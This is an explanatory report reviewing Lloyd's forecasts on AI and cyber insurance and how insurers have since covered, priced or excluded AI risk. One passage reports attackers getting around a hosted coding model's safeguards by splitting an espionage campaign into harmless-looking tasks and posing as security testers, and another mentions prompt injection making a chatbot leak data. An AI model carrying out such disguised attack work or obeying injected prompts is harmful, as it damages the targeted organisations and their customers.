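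Some of these losses could occur without an attacker. Early in 2023 people discovered that certain nonsense strings made OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 behave unpredictably, a problem OpenAI later fixed. Lloyd's also warned that insurers who separately used language models for underwriting might unknowingly make the same errors, much like the clinics that shared one diagnostic model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, though it involved neither generative AI nor an attack. A widely used AI service could fail on a similar scale.

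### What the narrower scope left out

The 2019 report covers many lines of insurance, and much of it is about ethics, law and regulation. The 2024 report covers only cyber, which allows it to follow an attack from the discovery of a flaw to the insured loss and to distinguish frequent small losses from rare catastrophes. The 2019 discussion of cyber does not make that distinction.

Lloyd's kept this focus by leaving out two of the three subjects it grouped under "AI safety". One was harmful content, including bias, privacy, copyright and disinformation. Lloyd's acknowledged that such content could affect policies other than cyber but considered it outside the report's scope. Disinformation had been central to the 2019 report's account of political risk, so the 2024 report does not update that account.

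The other was autonomous AI with advanced capabilities, which Lloyd's excluded because there was too little "quantitative or even qualitative" information about the risk. That left the malicious use of AI by people. Separating the two was reasonable in early 2024, when most criminals would have used a model to draft an email or check some code, but has since become harder.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code tool to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. This was malicious use, because people chose the targets, but the AI also carried out most of the attack by itself. An insurer that studied only malicious use or only autonomous AI would have missed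 part of the risk.

The case also weakens Lloyd's claim about safeguards. In its 2024 report, Lloyd's treats freely available models as the main danger and says that users of hosted models cannot get around the restrictions "in any meaningful way". These attackers used a hosted model from a company that monitors its users. They got around its restrictions by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless and pretending to be carrying out security tests. Anthropic did detect the campaign and ban the accounts, which it could not have done if the attackers had run a model on their own computers.

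### Did smaller losses grow and then level off?

In 2024, Lloyd's expected smaller cyber losses to become more frequent, severe and varied over the next 12 to 24 months, then level off as defences caught up. Its press release of 12 March 2024, *Generative AI is reshaping the cyber threat landscape*, repeats the forecast. By this forecast, the levelling off should have begun between March 2025 and March 2026.

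The report's section on vulnerability discovery argues that attackers' tools will probably outpace defenders' because attackers have stronger incentives. Lloyd's did not explain why that advantage would disappear within two years.

Later evidence suggests that AI has helped both attackers and defenders. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The results support what Lloyd's said about the falling cost of finding flaws, and show how defences might catch up. But a patch protects a business only after the business installs it, which can take a long time with old industrial equipment.

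Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of performance and strategy, said in *Q2 Market Message 2026* (Lloyd's, 2026), a presentation dated 14 May, that cyber threats were still evolving and that AI was adding complexity, according to *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors and uncertainty* (Wells, 2026). That September Lloyd's chief executive, Patrick Tiernan, wrote in *Chief Executive's statement on the Half Year Results 2026* (Tiernan, 2026) that cyber warfare and the weaponisation of AI were increasing the range of threats and the speed at which they develop. Neither executive described a levelling off, but they were judging threats, and the forecast was about losses. Better defences can keep the number of claims steady even as threats increase.

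Falling cyber prices are weak evidence against a severe AI-driven rise in small claims, since insurers would probably have responded to one by trying to charge more. Wells reports that Lloyd's rated the adequacy of cyber prices as "marginal" and expected "rapid weakening" as rates fell. Lloyd's annual report for 2025 had already described cyber as at or near marginal pricing, according to S&P Global. The evidence is weak because insurers may have cut prices simply to compete for customers. Growth in smaller losses remains plausible, but a fair test of the levelling off would need yearly claim counts, adjusted for the number of policies.

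### Catastrophes and the assumption behind the forecast

Lloyd's expected a smaller increase in catastrophes. Most criminals want to avoid attention from powerful states, so they try to limit an attack to their chosen victims. When a criminal attack becomes a catastrophe, it is usually because those limits failed. AI might help criminals reach more businesses, but it might also help them limit their attacks more effectively. Lloyd's therefore predicted that "manageable" catastrophes would become moderately more frequent.

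The report treated state-backed attacks separately because their purpose may be indiscriminate destruction. It expected AI to make cyber weapons more effective but was unsure whether governments would use them more often. The two categories can overlap. The UK and US governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which also spread far beyond Ukraine.

Lloyd's considered a sharp rise in catastrophe risk very unlikely without "massive improvements in AI effectiveness", which it thought industry oversight and governance made improbable. This was the weakest part of the forecast, since the same report's executive summary describes a "pivotal breakdown in AI governance". Governance also mostly restricted who could use a model and for what, and did little to stop developers from building better ones. The massive improvements did happen. In 2023 a leading model could suggest how to exploit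 a flaw, and by late 2025 one could carry out most of an espionage campaign.

That does not mean that catastrophes have increased sharply. Wells reports that in May 2026 Turk described cyber as a market "without the benefit of historical catastrophe loss data", so insurers still had no record of major catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. But a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk. If the annual chance of one is 5%, the chance of two years without one is 0.95², or about 90%. If AI doubles the annual chance to 10%, the chance is still 81%. The forecast may still be right, but its main reason for reassurance no longer holds.

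Lloyd's seems to have become more cautious. Turk said that uncertainty about how severe losses could be and how they accumulate called for conservatism. She also said that Lloyd's was updating its realistic disaster scenarios for cyber, and urged the market to push it further. Lloyd's uses these hypothetical events to test how much syndicates could lose. In a separate statement, the chief executive of Lloyd's described AI as reshaping risk "from life sciences to kinetic conflict" and as a source of new assets to insure.

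According to Wells, Turk also said it was not always clear whether underwriters meant their cyber policies to include liability, a problem Lloyd's had raised in 2019. Seven years later, a business whose chatbot defrauds its customers could therefore still find that nobody had decided whether its cyber policy covered the customers' claims. Insurance Times reported that Lloyd's was working with the Lloyd's Market Association on clearer wording.

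## What insurers were told to do and what they did

Lloyd's ended the executive summary of its 2019 report with ten "actionable insights" for insurers. They fall under three aims, though Lloyd's did not group them.

| Aim | What Lloyd's recommended |
|---|---|
| Govern data and models | Address bias in data; consider data brokering; make systems transparent and explainable; involve a wider range of people in design; monitor systems over time; support regulation and ethical frameworks; raise awareness |
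| Invest in skills and start-ups | Recruit and retrain staff; work with "insurTech" firms, start-ups that bring new technology to insurance |
| Understand clients' AI and adapt products | Explore how AI will affect products and processes |

Seven of the report's ten recommendations concern data and models. Only the last covers how insurers' clients use AI, and it is partly about insurers' own operations. None of the ten is about checking the wording of existing policies, although the report's discussion of cyber insurance says insurers will have to define the insured event carefully.

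Lloyd's gave insurers some practical advice, such as to watch a model's "test set error", its error on data not used to train it. If that error rises, the world has probably changed since the model was trained. Other recommendations were too general to act on, such as the call for "more voices" in the debate about AI. An underwriter could hardly tell whether they had followed that advice.

Lloyd's also said that bigger data sets would help insurers understand and price risks. That depends on what the data describe, since insurers would learn little about driverless cars from ten million claims against human drivers.

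The advice to work with start-ups most clearly matches what insurers later did, because two companies from the Lloyd's Lab now sell AI insurance. However, the Lab was already running when the report came out, so this work can't be credited to the report.

### Cover for an algorithm's wrong decisions

The report's main product idea was insurance for companies that supply algorithms to other businesses. Suppose a company sells fraud-detection software to an online shop. The shop loses sales if the algorithm blocks genuine orders and loses goods if it accepts stolen cards. The shop may then claim against the supplier, whose policy would pay for the algorithm's wrong decisions.

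Lloyd's set the condition that insurers first test the algorithm's "statistical theory, the infrastructure and its reliability". It did not explain these terms. Statistical theory presumably means whether the method suits the data and supports the claimed error rate. Infrastructure would include the computers and data feeds the algorithm depends on, and reliability means whether it keeps working in use. Lloyd's added that the algorithm might be "self-learning", in which case test results apply only to the version tested.

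Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, had already been selling a similar product, aiSure, since 2018, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An AI developer guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers the developer's liability under that guarantee.

### Armilla and Testudo

Armilla, a Canadian start-up, sells something close to what Lloyd's described. It designed a product warranty and a liability policy in the Lloyd's Lab in 2023, according to Lloyd's page *Armilla AI*. It is now a coverholder, which means a managing agent has authorised it to accept risks on a syndicate's behalf. The liability policy went on sale in April 2025. Chaucer (2025), the lead underwriter, said the policy covered hallucinations (false or misleading outputs) and model drift (a decline in performance over time).

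*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla, reports that Armilla assessed the AI model beforehand and the policy paid if the insurer judged that the model had since performed below initial expectations. A mistake by the AI was not enough on its own. The company's example was a chatbot that gave correct information 95% of the time at first and later only 85%. This trigger closely resembles the rising test error that the report advised watching for.

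This leaves a large gap in cover. If the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, it gets 5,000 of them wrong even at 95% accuracy. A customer misled by one of those answers may have a good claim against the business, but a policy with this trigger would not cover it. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented. Armilla said its policy would have covered that loss only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected.

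The cover has since broadened. In January, Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25m per organisation and added cover for mistakes by AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives a further limit of $5m per model. In one of its examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy that the retailer doesn't offer, and the insurance pays for the resulting class action. The example doesn't mention a fall in performance. In another example, about an agent that places orders, cover still depends on an agreed measure of accuracy. The trigger therefore seems to vary with the wording of each policy.

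These limits are higher than businesses might get elsewhere. A broker told the Financial Times that a general technology policy with a $5m limit might pay only $25,000 for AI liabilities. Armilla's limit for a single model is 200 times that amount.

Armilla says it can price this cover without years of claims data. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told Reuters (*Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*, 2025) that the company's tests showed how likely a failure was in different uses and what losses might follow. By January 2026 Armilla had more than 500 evaluations to draw on.

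Tests are useful for common failures but much less so for rare, expensive ones. If an insurer watched 500 systems for a year and saw no claim that reached $5m, the true annual chance of such a claim could still be as high as 0.6% per system, at 95% confidence, because 0.994^500 is about 0.05. The insurer would need $30,000 a year per system for these claims alone if the chance were 0.6%, but only $3,000 if it were 0.06%, and it could not tell from that year's data which price was right.

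Testudo, which began underwriting in January 2026, relies less on testing. Its policy covers third-party claims over what generative AI produces, including legal costs and damages. Atrium, a Lloyd's managing agent, says support from Atrium and the insurer QBE raised the limit to $9.25m per policyholder. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the company could quote a price within an hour from "high-level factors": who provides the underlying model, what the business uses it for, and what kind of business it is. Testudo also analyses US court cases to see where liability arises.

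An hour leaves little time for the tests that Lloyd's made a condition in 2019. The approach may still be reasonable when thousands of businesses use the same few models, since the chance of a lawsuit probably depends heavily on how each business uses them. But court records lag behind the technology and omit failures that nobody has sued over.

### Beazley and CFC

Other insurers have added AI to policies they already sell. On 17 September 2026 Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology liability policies covered AI-related risks, as Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported. It did this with an endorsement, an amendment to the policy, that spells out existing cover. Alessandro Lezzi, Beazley's head of cyber risks, said that policies "should not add to this uncertainty" about AI. The endorsement made the cover clearer to clients but probably added little to it. *What Beazley's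 AI cyber endorsement does and doesn't cover* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that the endorsement dealt with attackers' use of AI but left questions about the client's own use.

Beazley addressed part of that gap a week later. Business Quarter's *Beazley expands cyber cover for AI failures* (2026) describes two additions: cover for earnings lost when a client has to shut down an AI system because it performs badly, and cover for allegations that a client's use of AI broke regulations. Business interruption insurance often requires an outage, and a firm that switches off a pricing system because it keeps quoting absurd prices has not had one. The firm therefore has a reason to leave the system running if it lacks shutdown cover. But shutdown cover also lets the client partly control when a loss occurs, so the insurer has to define poor performance carefully.

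CFC, another specialist insurer, added explicit AI language to seven of its policies in June 2026. According to Insurance Age's *CFC embeds AI coverage across portfolio*, the changes deal with hallucination, AI-generated content and model drift. In September, CFC extended the approach to cyber cover for financial institutions and to its intellectual property policy.

CFC and Armilla disagree about whether AI needs its own policy. Nick Line, CFC's chief underwriting officer, said that AI "interacts with the same risks that insurers have always covered" (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *CFC introducing affirmative AI coverage*). On that view, bad tax advice is a professional indemnity claim whether a person or a model wrote it. Armilla argues that older policies do not fit the ways AI fails and that clients need separate cover.

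Chaucer and Armilla have tried to combine the two approaches. Armilla describes a joint structure in which Chaucer's cyber and technology policy pays for breaches, outages and failed technology services, while a separate policy pays for bad outputs when no cyber event has occurred. Each policy has its own limit, so a large AI claim can't use up the client's cyber cover. The boundary between the policies may still cause disputes. If a prompt injection makes a chatbot reveal confidential data, for example, insurers could treat it as an attack or as a bad output.

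### Silent AI exposure and exclusions

Lloyd's had expected insurers to respond to AI by developing products. It only briefly raised the possibility of excluding AI from coverage, in its discussion of medical malpractice, and did not consider what would happen if insurers found they had been covering AI without meaning to.

"Silent cyber" was a precedent. NotPetya caused losses under policies written without cyber attacks in mind, and Lloyd's then began requiring insurers to state whether they covered such losses. Leung and colleagues think silent AI is harder to resolve, because AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to cause it, the product that failed or just part of the background.

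Many US insurers are choosing exclusions. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced a generative AI exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. W. R. Berkley has filed a broader "absolute" exclusion for several lines, including professional and directors' liability. Ross, citing the Financial Times, reports that AIG and Great American have also asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* contrasts this with certain UK insurers, which are moving to affirmative wording.

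Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material. They found a visible position in 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of these, 52.7% were affirmative, 27.5% were silent and 19.7% were exclusions. They acknowledge that the affirmative share is an upper bound, because they counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. The share also reflects their choice of products, since 14 of the 26 were affirmative to begin with. The figures do not show how much of the insurance that businesses hold would pay for an AI loss.

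Insurers that exclude AI do so mainly because they have few past claims from which to set a price and fear that one failure could produce claims from many clients. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one client, but could not readily price a mistake by an AI provider that affected many clients at once. Affirmative cover does not remove that problem. If 100 policyholders each had $5m of cover for systems built on the same faulty model, claims could total $500m. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers insurers against losses that accumulate in this way.

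Critics object that exclusions leave businesses to bear the losses themselves. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls insurance "an accidental brake on American AI adoption" and proposes independent checks on AI systems and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. A broad exclusion may also remove cover for ordinary losses. If an architect uses AI to check a drawing and the roof later leaks, an insurer might argue that the claim arose from AI.

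Some of the strongest warnings about gaps in cover come from companies that sell policies to fill them. Lewin-Smith said traditional underwriters were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand". He may well be right, but Testudo gains customers when other insurers exclude AI.

### How the LMA reads its own wordings

A Lloyd's policy can apply to AI without mentioning it. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) publishes model clauses that its members may use, and in 2024 it reviewed how its cyber clauses would apply to AI. It later updated the review to include clauses published up to November 2025. The LMA treats AI as a kind of software, which brings it within the definition of "Computer System" in many of these clauses. The definition includes systems "owned or operated by the Insured or any other party", so it also includes an AI model that the client rents from an outside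 provider.

The LMA rated the potential AI exposure under each clause. "Low" means the clause fully excludes cyber risks. "Medium" means it excludes them but restores some cover, or grants cover with a limitation. "High" means it grants full cover with no cyber-specific restriction.

Under this reading, some AI losses are already excluded. Suppose an AI system controls a factory furnace and overheats it, causing a fire. If the property policy has a full cyber exclusion, the insurer may refuse to pay, even though nobody attacked the system and the exclusion doesn't mention AI. If the policy instead has a clause with a "high" rating, the insurer might have to pay for a risk it never considered when setting the price.

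Based on the review, silent AI exposure looks smaller than the term implies, at least in policies that use these clauses, but the ratings are only indicative and a policy's other terms also count. In its survey of loss scenarios, the LMA asked underwriters about exclusions but did not publish the answers, saying they would mean little without an exact clause and set of facts.

### Insurers' own use of AI

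The 2019 report also encouraged insurers to use AI themselves, in customer service, underwriting, fraud detection, claims, pricing and sales. Its best evidence was two cases with figures supplied by the organisations involved.

One was Lloyd's own help desk for international trading advice. Lloyd's said AI had cut the time to search for an answer from several minutes to seconds "whilst maintaining accuracy", but it did not say how it had measured accuracy.

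The other case came from AXA XL, which had worked with the software company Expert System on a program that reads engineers' reports on commercial buildings. The program could read 50 reports in five minutes or less. Further review took about eight hours on average, compared with ten to twenty hours per account before. If both figures refer to the same work, the program saved between 20% and 60% of the time. This is far less than its reading speed implies, because people still did most of the work.

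The program also let AXA XL process every survey, not just a sample as before. This may matter more than the hours saved, because a serious fire risk can go unnoticed in an unread report. AXA XL did not report how often the program missed or misread something.

Lloyd's warned of three problems with such uses. The first was bias. It suggested that models could predict premiums from past risk assessments, but if underwriters had overcharged businesses in certain areas, the models might continue to do so.

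Lloyd's also called for systems to be explainable, "especially in critical situations". An underwriter who can't say why a model rejected a customer can't easily correct a mistake or defend the decision to a regulator. Lloyd's wanted clearer accountability for decisions "without sacrificing AI performance", though the two aims may conflict.

Lloyd's also thought an AI project would "most likely fail" if the staff who had to use it were not involved from the start. It gave no figures for this, but AXA XL's experience offers some support. Six of AXA XL's risk consultants worked on the program with technologists from around the world, and the company considered the consultants' continuous involvement essential because the system could learn only what they taught it.
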